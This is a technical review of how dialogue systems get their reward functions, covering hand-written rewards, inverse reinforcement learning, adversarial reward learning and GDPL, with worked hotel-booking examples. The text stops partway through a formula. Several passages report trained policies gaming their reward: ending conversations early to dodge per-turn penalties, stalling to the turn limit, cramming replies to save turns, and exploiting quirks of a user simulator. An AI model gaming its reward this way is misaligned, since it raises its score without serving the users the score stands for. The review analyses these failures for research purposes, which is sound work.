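# Learning Reward and Evaluation Functions for Dialogue Systems from User Behaviour

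## How a dialogue system is scored and what its logs contain

A dialogue system is a program that holds conversations with people, in text or speech. Some answer questions, some carry out tasks such as booking a hotel, and some provide company. Developers can write a system's behaviour by hand or train it to imitate recorded conversations, and since the late 1990s they have also let systems learn by trial and error. Learning by trial and error requires a score that marks some conversations as better than others.

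Researchers at first wrote the scoring rule by hand, and many still do. Others learn it from recorded conversations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the recorded behaviour as goal-directed and infers a reward that would explain it. A learned evaluator predicts how a user will rate a response or react to it. Most IRL work on dialogue dates from 2008 to 2020, and the language-model chatbots that followed have mostly relied on evaluators. With either method, tuning a system to the learned score may improve the system or may only raise its score.

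### A conversation as a series of decisions

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap five-star hotel. The system answers that there is none and offers a three-star hotel. The traveller would rather have four stars, even at a higher price, and also needs parking. The system finds a moderately priced four-star hotel with parking. If the traveller then accepts and the system makes the booking, the conversation has taken three turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it.

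*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes such an exchange as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. At each turn the system has a state, which summarises the conversation so far, including the latest message, the traveller's constraints and the number of hotels that match. It then takes an action, such as sending a reply or looking something up in a database. The rule or model that picks the action is called the policy. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from earlier turns. If it omits the traveller's request for parking, the policy cannot take that request into account.

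After each action the system receives a reward, a number that a reward function assigns to that action in that state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the conversation:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and in full when it equals 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so whoever writes the reward function decides what the system learns to do.

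### The hand-written reward

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that most work on task-oriented systems used the same kind of reward: a large bonus for success, a large penalty for failure, and a small penalty per turn to keep conversations short. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a version for travel bookings in which the system receives 2L at the end for success or −L for failure, and −1 for every turn, where L is the maximum number of turns.

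Takanobu and colleagues used this rule with L = 40. Without discounting, the three-turn hotel booking has a return of 80 − 3 = 77. If the system had found no cheap five-star hotel, booked the three-star one without asking and closed the conversation, it would have failed in one turn, with a return of −40 − 1 = −41. The rule correctly ranks the first dialogue higher, and it ranks every success above every failure, because a successful booking that takes all 40 turns still earns 40.

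But awarding the 80 points requires knowing that the traveller wanted four stars and parking. In an experiment, the researchers know this because they wrote the goal themselves. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that a system in real use normally doesn't have this information. Goals also shift during a conversation, and the traveller mentioned parking only in the second message. Checking against a written goal can also give the wrong result for a conversation that went well. In an example from Su and colleagues, a paid participant was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The participant forgot to ask for the address, so the automatic check recorded a failure, but the participant rated the conversation a success.

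Current work on language-model agents still uses this sort of check. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, simulates airline and retail customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a task counts as a success if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, which is tested by string matching. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer and then asked them how it had gone. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check (a reward of 0) to be successful, and 33% of those that passed (a reward of 1) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check need not be wrong in every such case, because participants were acting out somebody else's errand and could overlook a mistake. Some of the disagreement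 may also come from errors that audits have found in the benchmark's own tasks. Still, this much disagreement makes the check a poor guide to whether customers think they got what they came for.

The bonus also comes late. Perhaps the best move in the hotel conversation was to offer an alternative when the first search found nothing, but that turn earned −1, the same as a useless turn. The training program has to learn from many conversations which moves lead to the 80 points, and Kwan and colleagues give this sparse signal as one reason such systems learn slowly.

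An obvious remedy is to give points for intermediate steps. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tried this on τ-bench's airline tasks, with rewards such as 1 point for an action that matched the reference solution and 0.3 for any database lookup. Their 30-billion-parameter model passed 58% of test tasks before training, 68% after training on success alone, and 54% after training with these points. I would not rely heavily on the drop to 54%. Lookups were equally common in conversations that passed and conversations that failed, so points for them did not help distinguish success from failure. When the researchers reset the points according to how closely each kind of action was associated with success, and changed how training combined them with the final reward, the model passed 69.5%.

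 The runs also differed in learning rate, and Modecrua and colleagues put about 70% of the gap between 54% and 68% down to that.

Finally, the rule can train a system to end conversations early. Early in training, a policy rarely completes a booking. If it quits immediately, its return is −41. If it continues for n turns and succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 80p − 40(1 − p) − n, which is better than quitting only when p is above (n − 1)/120. In a ten-turn conversation, a policy that succeeds less than 7.5% of the time therefore scores better by quitting immediately. Peng and colleagues observed policies that "failed fast" to avoid the penalty per turn. To counter this, they started training with 100 conversations from a rule-based system and kept those examples until the learner succeeded about as often as the rules did.

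With other reward values, a slow success can even score lower than a quick failure. Su and colleagues gave 20 points for success, nothing for failure and −1 per turn, in conversations of up to 30 turns, so a success on turn 25 would score −5 and an immediate failure would score −1.

In Takanobu and colleagues' tests, one policy trained on the hand-written reward averaged 2.99 turns and succeeded 28.9% of the time. It packed as much as it could into each reply to save turns. The human conversations in the same collection averaged 7.37 turns, with 75% success. Two other learning methods given the same reward took about ten turns and succeeded in 50.8% and 59.1% of conversations, so the reward encourages short conversations but does not always produce them. Short conversations may not be desirable for a social chatbot, since Gao and colleagues note that developers of such systems try to maximise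 the number of turns as a measure of engagement.

### What a log holds

Suppose the hotel company logs its conversations. The log contains the traveller's messages and the replies from the system or a human operator. Some conversations have a rating, such as a thumbs-up. Many more contain unprompted reactions, such as a thank-you, a complaint or a repeated request. If the company can link conversations to accounts, the log also shows whether the traveller came back. It seldom includes the traveller's goal, which is needed to compute the hand-written reward.

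Users rarely rate a dialogue system's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from an internal Google coding assistant, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. A language model that checked their next messages for sentiment found it in about 8%, and nearly all of it was negative. That sentiment correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether a developer came back in later weeks. People return to or abandon a work tool for many reasons besides the tone of their last few conversations.

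Silence is harder to interpret, because a traveller who leaves without a word may have found a hotel or lost patience. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a scorer that turns a user's reaction into a number from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), and treats silence, sarcasm and thanks only for the effort as no clear verdict. This avoids some false labels, but it means the system learns only from users who speak plainly. Even with explicit complaints, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on their content improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

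### Demonstration or verdict

The same log can be read in two ways. The first treats the operator's turns as a demonstration and looks for the reward that would explain them. Suppose a human operator found no cheap five-star hotel and asked the traveller before booking anything else. The question added a turn, so a reward that only penalised turns could not explain it. The operator must have valued the traveller's consent, or something that consent makes more likely. This is the reasoning behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Paek and Pieraccini brought to dialogue in 2008. It depends on the operator being good at the job, and Su and colleagues saw no reason to assume that, especially where speech recognition garbles what the user said. The second reading treats the traveller's turns as a demonstration of what the traveller wants.

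Under the other reading, the user's response is a judgement of the conversation, and an evaluator is trained to predict it. If the traveller clicked thumbs-up after the booking, the conversation becomes a training example of one that gets a thumbs-up. The idea goes back at least to 1997, when Walker and colleagues fitted a formula for user satisfaction. The operator can be mediocre, since bad conversations are as useful as good ones for learning what users dislike. But the evaluator can learn to miss the same errors that users miss. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be happy with a plausible but subtly wrong answer.

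### Using the score, and what counts as improvement

The simplest use of an evaluator is re-ranking, in which the system drafts several responses and sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the system converses, collects rewards, and updates its policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. When the policy starts out as a language model, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the probabilities of its responses move away from those of the starting model. This discourages the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

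Reinforcement learning needs more conversations than most developers can get from people, so they often train against a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Older simulators drew a goal at random and followed rules to pursue it, while many newer ones are language models given a role to play. Simulated users tend to be easier to serve than real ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which volunteered information and rarely expressed anger. An A/B test assigns live users at random to different versions of the system and compares the results. Gao and colleagues consider evidence from live users more reliable because these users bring their own tasks, though a bad version can annoy them or disrupt the service.

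Claims that a system has "improved" can refer to different results. The evaluator score may have gone up, which developers can establish without involving users. The new version may receive more of the user signal in live use, such as more thumbs-ups or return visits. Or the outcome that the signal is supposed to stand for may be better, such as a solved problem, a suitable hotel or lasting satisfaction.

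These can come apart. An evaluator might favour cheerful replies that leave actual travellers cold, and travellers might reward a confident promise of parking at a hotel that has none. Research on online platforms has run into the same difficulty. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022)

 describes a change that drives some users away while those who remain stay longer. Average session length rises, but, as the same paper points out, the number of active users or the total volume of engagement across the whole user base can help to reveal the loss. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) treats value to the user as a hidden quantity behind clicks, shares and other signals on Twitter. To estimate it, the method needs at least one signal for which the developers already know how likely it is that the user got something of value. That knowledge has to come from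 outside the engagement data. For the hotel company, it might mean checking whether the traveller who asked for parking had somewhere to leave the car.

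## Inferring a reward from conversations conducted by experts

A good hotel operator weighs extra questions against a better booking in every conversation, but may be unable to say how many questions a better booking is worth. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the same problem in driving. Most adults can drive, but hardly anyone could state how many points a safe following distance should earn compared with staying in the right lane. They proposed an algorithm that infers such trade-offs from demonstrations, and the first dialogue studies used it or a related method.

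### Matching the expert's averages

The developer first chooses features, which are measurable properties of the conversation at each turn, such as whether a booking has just gone through. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features and that only the weights are unknown:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature, averaged over the conversations that the policy produces:

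μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are. A policy that matches the operators' feature expectations does as well as the operators by their own standard, even if that standard remains unknown.

The developer estimates the operators' feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over their logged conversations. The algorithm then runs as follows:

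1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the operators beat every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger margin.
3. If the margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train the best policy for these weights, measure its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

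At the end the developer can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the developer can mix them, drawing one policy at random at the start of each conversation, with probabilities that bring the averages within ε of the operators'. If w* stands for the operators' true weights, the mixture's return is then close to theirs:

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng point out that this guarantee covers only performance. The algorithm may not recover the true reward, and a reward of zero everywhere would make any behaviour optimal.

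They also calculated how many demonstrations are enough. For k features, a discount factor γ, a tolerance ε and an accepted failure probability δ, the number is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ). With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 12,000 conversations. That is a worst-case figure, and in their tests on a simulated grid, a handful of demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert.

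### How length gets the credit for success

Suppose the hotel company uses two features. One equals 1 on the turn when a correct booking goes through, and the other equals 1 on every turn. Without discounting, their totals averaged over conversations are the success rate and the average number of turns. The operators have a success rate of 0.9 and average 6 turns, while the current policy has a success rate of 0.6 and averages 4 turns.

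The difference is (0.3, 2). With only one policy to compare against, the margin is widest when the weights point in the direction of this difference, which makes them about 0.15 for a booking and 0.99 for a turn. One extra turn is worth nearly seven bookings because the difference in length is the larger number. The operators probably talked for longer because they asked the questions that led to good bookings, but the subtraction does not distinguish the questions from their result.

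Suppose also that the company cuts conversations off at 40 turns and counts those as failures. The best policy under these weights stalls until the cut-off and never books anything. Its averages are (0, 40), and the second round has to find weights under which the operators beat this policy as well as the original one. The widest margin is where the two margins are equal:

0.3w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.9w₁ − 34w₂, so w₁ = 60w₂

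A booking is now worth 60 turns, so a policy no longer earns more reward by stalling than by booking. But length still has a positive weight, so the next policy books as late as it can. If it succeeds 90% of the time in 39 turns, the third round compares the operators with an equally successful but slower policy. Setting the margins equal again gives 0.3w₁ + 2w₂ = −33w₂, which makes the weight on length negative.

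| Round | Weights | Policy trained on them (success, turns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A booking is worth 0.15 turns | 0%, 40 |
| 2 | A booking is worth 60 turns | 90%, 39 |
| 3 | A booking makes up for 117 turns, each of which now costs points | 92%, 5 |

Rescaling the features improves the first answer. Both features already lie between 0 and 1 at each step, as Abbeel and Ng require, but a booking happens once while turns add up. If the developer divides the turn count by 40, the first difference becomes (0.3, 0.05), and a booking is worth 240 turns from the start. The resulting policy no longer loses bookings by prolonging conversations, but it still prolongs the successful ones because length still has a positive weight. That weight turns negative only after a comparison with this slow policy, and the result is the same 117 turns as before. Scaling saves a round in this example, but a developer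 who stopped after one subtraction would get the sign of the length weight wrong with or without it.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them demonstrated several driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so the car kept crashing into them. The learned reward gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, but it also misplaced a little credit on collisions, giving them a weight of 0.009 although the driver was indifferent to them.

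More rounds cannot make up for a feature that the developer left out. If operators ask before changing the star rating because they care about the traveller's consent, and no feature records consent, the method will attribute their behaviour to length or success instead. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance is limited by how far the true reward departs from a weighted sum of the chosen features, so their guarantee is reassuring only if those features cover nearly everything that matters.

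### Maximum-entropy IRL

The example also ends oddly, because the algorithm is designed to match the operators even though the third policy succeeds more often than they do and takes fewer turns. It can match their averages of 0.9 for success and 6 turns exactly by using the third policy for 91% of travellers, the original policy for 6% and the 39-turn policy for 3%, but some travellers then get a very poor service. A developer who inspected the policies would choose the third one.

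Many different mixtures can match the same averages, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principled way to choose. Of all the probability distributions over complete conversations that match the expert's averages, their method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the averages require. If f_ζ stands for the feature totals of a conversation ζ, and θ for the weights, that distribution is

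P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Conversations with equal returns are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the return. Suppose a booking has a weight of 3 and each turn a weight of −0.2. A six-turn success has a return of 1.8 and a four-turn failure has −0.8, so the model considers that particular success about 13 times as likely as that failure.

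Fitting the weights means making the operators' logged conversations as probable as possible. The direction in which to adjust them is

(operators' average features) − (average features expected under the current weights)

If the current weights produce conversations averaging 0.6 and 4, the difference is again (0.3, 2), and the first adjustment again raises the weight on length. But each adjustment is small, and the program recalculates the expected averages after each one. As soon as the expected average length exceeds six turns, the program lowers the weight on length. It stops when both averages match the experts'.

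Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For trips held back from training, the most likely route under the learned reward overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% when the fastest route was used as the prediction. The learned reward therefore captured something beyond speed, although speed alone explained most of what the drivers did.

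Conversations are harder to model than driving routes because an operator can't be sure how a user will answer a question, whereas a driver knows where a turn leads. Ziebart and colleagues handled chance events by multiplying in their probabilities, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Operators often ask questions because they don't know what the user wants, so this assumption fits dialogue badly.

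It also overvalues gambles. The model weights an action by the average of exp(return) over everything that may follow. An action with an even chance of returning 4 or 0 therefore counts as much as a certain return of 3.3, although its average return is 2. To explain why an operator checks before booking, the model has to assign extra reward to something in the careful conversation, perhaps the question itself. Later versions based on causal entropy correct this.

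### The first dialogue studies, 2008 to 2014

In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini (2008) reviewed the usefulness of methods such as reinforcement learning to companies that build commercial speech systems. They objected that the reward "is almost always set by intuition, not data". Su and colleagues credit them with inferring a reward from conversations between people, but Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara (2014), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment*, describe them as proposing IRL as a line of research, which is what one would expect of a review.

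*Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa, 2010) applied the idea to Wizard-of-Oz conversations, in which a hidden person chose the system's replies. In such experiments, the operator typically sees the speech-understanding software's interpretation of the user's words, which contains varying amounts of error. According to Kwan and colleagues, this was the first study to learn a dialogue reward from a human expert. It represented the reward as a weighted sum of features, as Abbeel and Ng had done, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

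In *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014) used recordings of people giving spoken commands to a robotic wheelchair. The data contained 17 dialogues with 2,853 user utterances. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the utterances into 11 intentions, such as "turn right a little" or "follow the right wall". For features, the researchers paired each of nine keywords with each of the wheelchair's 24 available actions, giving 216 combinations.

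A policy trained on the learned reward chose the expert's action in all 11 states. However, the "expert" was a strategy that the researchers' own model had produced, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can find a reward consistent with a known strategy, but nothing about human operators. Chinaei and Chaib-draa left real caregivers to future work.

Even in this clean test, the features did not let the reward distinguish "turn right a little" from "follow the right wall", because both contain the keyword "right". In both states, the two corresponding actions each earned about 1 point. A wheelchair that followed the wall when its user asked for a slight turn would therefore score almost the same as one that made the turn.

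Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara did use human experts. Their data came from a French game that teaches young people about jobs in the plastics industry, in which the player visits a factory to build a joystick. The experts were seven people who played the factory staff and instructed players in 1,250 conversations. An earlier system that imitated these conversations directly had left players rather dissatisfied. A reward for short conversations would not have suited the game either, since players sometimes talked to the characters just for fun.

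The researchers treated each of the game's 12 conversations as a separate problem and inferred one reward value for every state, with no features to share information between states. They used Bayesian IRL, which estimates how probable each possible reward function is, given the operators' choices:

P(R | choices) ∝ exp(α × ΣQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × P(R)

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, P(R) is the probability assigned to R before seeing any data, and α expresses confidence in the operators. The program starts from some reward function, changes one value slightly, solves the whole reinforcement-learning problem again and decides whether to keep the change. It repeats this up to 2,000 times, with a refinement that skips states unlike any in the log.

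Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara compared the learned policy with the operators' logged choices. On average across the 12 conversations, the policy agreed with the operators about 25% of the time, compared with 17% for a policy based on random rewards and 18% for one based on how often operators visited each state. It beat both alternatives in eight of the 12 conversations. The four exceptions included the three conversations with the most states. The algorithm took a week to run on the largest, which had 432 states.

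The 25% agreement rate is low, though a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state cannot match all seven people when they chose differently. The count used the conversations from which the program had inferred the reward, so agreement on new conversations could be even lower. The learned policies usually gave information and help when players asked for them, but they repeated themselves and often failed to say goodbye. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara planned to train a system with simulated users and then test it with real players, but the study stops before that stage.

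In the same year, Perez, Dent and Bouchard (2014) proposed IRL for customer service in *Customer care dialog management, an inverse reinforcement learning approach*. The amount of computation remained an obstacle for all such methods, because each new guess at the reward requires training another policy. Later researchers turned to adversarial training partly to avoid this.

### When the expert makes mistakes

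Su and colleagues objected to the cost of hidden operators and to the assumption that they act optimally. The wheelchair recordings show how hard the operator's job can be when speech recognition is poor. One user said "turn right a little" and the recogniser produced "10 writer little". An operator who sees only the second version must either guess or ask the user to repeat. The better choice depends on how often such output is wrong, which an operator new to the system can hardly know. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) reports that even one operator may try several strategies to find out which work, so a log can contain experiments as well as the operator's usual practice.

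How much it matters that the experts are suboptimal depends on what the system is for. Abbeel and Ng's method does not require an optimal expert, since it is only guaranteed to find a policy about as good as the demonstrations. Mediocre operators therefore produce a mediocre system, which a company may accept if it aims to save on staff.

Operators' mistakes do more damage when the company wants the reward itself, for example to train a system that outperforms the operators. Suppose the operators book correctly in 90% of conversations and another policy does so in 95%, with both taking six turns. If success and length are the only features, the operators score higher than this policy only under a reward that penalises correct bookings, so the method would infer from their errors that failure is better than success.

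Maximum-entropy IRL reduces this problem because it does not require every conversation to be optimal. It gives poor conversations a low probability, so a few blunders among many good conversations do little harm. But the formula assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. If operators regularly trust the recogniser too much, they will keep making the same serious mistake, and the learned reward will understate how bad it is.

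Bayesian IRL has a parameter, α, for the expert's reliability. Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara set it to 0.85, at which the operator is about 2.3 times as likely to choose an action as one whose expected return is lower by 1. A lower α would allow for more mistakes by the expert. They based the value on how much the experts agreed when annotating the data, which is a questionable guide to reliability because experts can share the same bad habits.

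*Dialogue POMDP components (Part II)* (Chinaei and Chaib-draa, 2014) accounts for noisy speech by inferring the reward within a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker does not know the true state and acts on probabilities for the possible ones. Asking the user to repeat a clear command looks like a wasted turn in the transcript, but it may have been the best choice for an operator who saw only "10 writer little". Using a POMDP means judging the operator's choice by the evidence available at the time. However, the probabilities still come from the model, so an operator who misjudged them would still appear to have unusual preferences.

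Another response is to use the demonstrations for something other than inferring the reward. *A Wizard of Oz Study* recommends using operators' conversations to build simulated users and to decide which states and actions the system needs, then using reinforcement learning to search for a better strategy than the operators'. In *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) used an imperfect expert to guide reinforcement learning. The expert that took the least effort to build was a model trained on unannotated pairs of user messages and replies. During training, they updated the expert with the learner's own conversations, which improved its demonstrations and helped the learner learn faster and perform better.

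Since the learner here gets its reward from elsewhere, the expert only has to steer it towards useful conversations. The operators therefore don't need to be excellent, but the company still has to decide what counts as a good conversation, which IRL was supposed to do for it. One way is to have people score the operators' conversations.

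## Learning the reward and the dialogue policy together

Adversarial IRL avoids training a new policy for every guess at the reward by updating the reward model and the policy in small, alternating steps. The first step adjusts the reward model to score the operators' turns higher than turns from the current policy. The second adjusts the policy to favour actions with higher scores. These steps repeat until the reward model can no longer distinguish the policy's turns from the operators'.

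Suppose the hotel operators check with the traveller before changing the star rating, and the policy does not. Checking is more common in the operators' turns, so its score rises and the policy starts to check. If the policy then checks before every search, checking becomes more common in its turns than in the operators', and the score falls. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique first used to produce images. Researchers call the scoring model a discriminator.

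### Scoring the whole conversation

*Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) trained a discriminator to estimate the probability that a complete restaurant-search conversation had succeeded. The policy received this probability at the end of the conversation as its only reward. After 6,000 conversations with a simulated user, the policy's success rate was 7.4% better than that of the supervised policy it started from. The improvement was 4.2% with a hand-written reward that gave points for each user constraint and request the system handled correctly.

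The hand-written reward was a fairly weak baseline, since a policy trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure did much better. The discriminator also relied on labelled successes, which IRL is supposed to do without. Before training the policy, Liu and Lane trained the discriminator on 500 successful conversations and 500 random ones, identifying the successes by checking them against the user's goal. They note that this information is usually missing in real use. With only 100 or 250 labelled successes, the learned score did not noticeably improve the policy. The method is therefore somewhere between IRL and a learned evaluator.

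As the policy changes, it may also find good ways to handle a request that the stored examples don't contain, and the discriminator will give them lower scores because they look different. Liu and Lane simulated users who gave positive feedback on 10% or 20% of conversations, and added those conversations to the discriminator's examples of success. This raised the final success rate. Training was still less stable than with a fixed reward because the discriminator's scores kept changing.

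### A reward for every turn

A single score at the end leaves the policy to work out which turns earned it. Takanobu and colleagues designed Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL) to score each turn. They start from the probability model of maximum-entropy IRL:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a complete conversation, R(τ) is its return under the current reward model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both updates use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. The policy π tries to bring its own conversations close to p, by minimising KL(π‖p). Writing this out shows that the policy has to maximise

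E_π[R(τ)] + H(π)

where E_π is the average over the policy's conversations and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when it spreads its choices more evenly. The policy therefore seeks reward but also has a reason to keep its behaviour varied.

The reward model moves p towards the human conversations and away from the policy's. The terms that do not depend on the reward model drop out, Z cancels, and what remains to maximise is

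E_H[R(τ)] − E_π[R(τ)]

where E_H is the average over the human conversations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this adjusts the weights in the direction of the operators' average features minus the policy's. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the same subtraction, but it recalculates the second average for the best behaviour under each new set of weights. GDPL uses conversations from whatever policy it has at the time, and this is how it avoids the expensive inner loop.

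GDPL then applies both updates turn by turn, partly because conversations of different lengths make whole-conversation returns noisy. The reward model gives each state s and action a a score f(s,a), and maximises

E_H[f(s,a)] − E_π[f(s,a)]

For each action the policy receives

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

and it maximises the discounted sum of these rewards over the rest of the conversation. The second term comes from the entropy in the policy's objective, and it pays the policy extra for actions that it rarely takes.

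Suppose the only decision left is whether to confirm a booking with the traveller or complete it without confirming. Let f be 2 for confirming and 0 for not confirming. A policy that does each half the time gets a reward of 2.69 for confirming and 0.69 for not confirming, so it shifts towards confirming. Once it confirms 88% of the time, both choices give a reward of 2.13 and the policy stops changing. With f alone as its reward, it would end up confirming every time, even if the operators sometimes did not.

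In the turn-by-turn objective, adding the same positive number to every f does not change the difference between the two averages, but it increases the policy's reward for each extra turn. A negative number decreases it. The reward model can therefore discourage long conversations only by giving low scores to the situations they lead to.

GDPL also splits the score into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

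Here s′ is the next state, g is the reward proper, and the terms with h are called shaping. The function h estimates how promising a state is. Suppose h is 0 at the start, 3 once the system knows that the traveller needs parking, and 0 at the end. Without discounting, the turn that reveals the need for parking earns 3 extra points and a later turn loses them. Over the whole conversation the shaping terms cancel except at the two ends, so they can give early credit for a useful question without rewarding questions asked for their own sake. The split is meant to make g easier to interpret and transfer, although the conversations alone do not determine how much of f belongs to g and how much to h.

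### GDPL with simulated travellers

Takanobu and colleagues tested GDPL on MultiWOZ, a set of 10,483 conversations in which people arrange hotels, restaurants, trains and other travel services. The policy chooses what to communicate, such as a hotel's price, and leaves the wording to another component. Every policy first imitated the human conversations for five passes through the data, then trained with a rule-based user simulator, which also supplied the test conversations.

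| Source of the reward | Turns | Matching bookings | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 9.83 | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Discriminator for whole conversations | 12.47 | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| GDPL, paid at the end | 7.49 | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| GDPL, paid every turn | 7.64 | 83.9% | 86.5% |
| None (human conversations) | 7.37 | 95.3% | 75.0% |

The rows for the hand-written rule and both versions of GDPL use the same kind of policy and the same training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Differences between these rows therefore come mainly from the reward. With its reward given only at the end, GDPL scored about 10 points lower, but still 17 points higher than the hand-written rule. The timing of the reward explains part of GDPL's advantage, and the rest must come from which behaviour is rewarded.

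GDPL's lead over the human conversations means less than it seems to, because the two were tested with different kinds of users. Success requires the system to provide everything the user asked for and to make bookings that meet all the constraints. The human operators did better on bookings but worse on information, probably because the people playing the travellers forgot to ask for some of the items on their instruction sheets, whereas a simulated traveller works through its list.

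When the researchers replaced the rule-based simulator with a neural network trained on the corpus, GDPL's success rate was 19.7%, compared with 18.3% for the hand-written reward. If they again used 1,000 test conversations, chance could easily explain the 1.4-point gap. This simulator often gave unreasonable replies, and every method did badly with it. Still, the result shows how much the learned reward depends on the simulator. The reward model learns from human conversations what operators do in situations that real travellers create, which helps little when a simulated traveller takes the conversation somewhere no person would.

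The simulator can also distort the reward model's scores. The state includes the user's latest action, so the model can distinguish human conversations from the policy's partly by detecting the simulated traveller, and the policy has little control over that part of its score. Training and testing also used the same simulator, so a policy could gain points by learning patterns specific to it. To find out how much of the 27-point gain over the hand-written reward would remain, a company would need to test the policy on at least a second, independently built simulator, and preferably on real customers.

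The human judges in Takanobu and colleagues' evaluation read conversations between the systems and the simulator, but did not talk to the systems themselves. For each of 100 user goals per rival system, three crowd workers compared a GDPL conversation with the rival's. Against a system trained with the same policy algorithm but a hand-written reward, GDPL won 59 comparisons on task success, lost 10 and drew 31. It won 74 and lost 13 on efficiency, and won 56 and lost 18 on quality, which covered redundant or inappropriate replies. The judges' preferences agree with the automatic scores, but they don't show whether a customer would have enjoyed the conversation.

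The researchers also looked at the returns that the learned reward assigned to GDPL's own test conversations. The number of conversations is in brackets. Some users made no requests or no bookings.

| Criterion | Mean return if fully met | Mean return otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Requested information | 8.4 (903) | −99.95 (76) |
| Matching bookings | 10.6 (450) | −48.2 (99) |
| Success | 11.2 (865) | −71.6 (135) |

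This is the best evidence that GDPL learned something about success, because the reward model was trained without labels for which conversations had succeeded. But an average can conceal failed conversations that had high returns. The very large penalties may also reflect the length of the conversations more than the traveller's disappointment, because most of the long conversations failed, and a long conversation that goes wrong accumulates a low score from each turn.

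### A reward for every word

A learned reward should be especially useful in open conversation, where there is no task outcome, such as a booking, to check. Earlier adversarial systems trained a discriminator to distinguish human replies from generated ones and used its score for the whole reply as the reward. This training could collapse, so that the system gave the same ungrammatical reply to every input.

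Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, treated each word as an action. The state consists of the previous two turns and the words of the reply so far, and the reward model scores every next word in that state. The training data were about 157,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. As in GDPL, the reward model raises the scores of human replies and lowers those of generated ones, and the policy has an incentive to keep its entropy high. But this version does not count all generated replies equally. It weights each one by

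exp(r) / q

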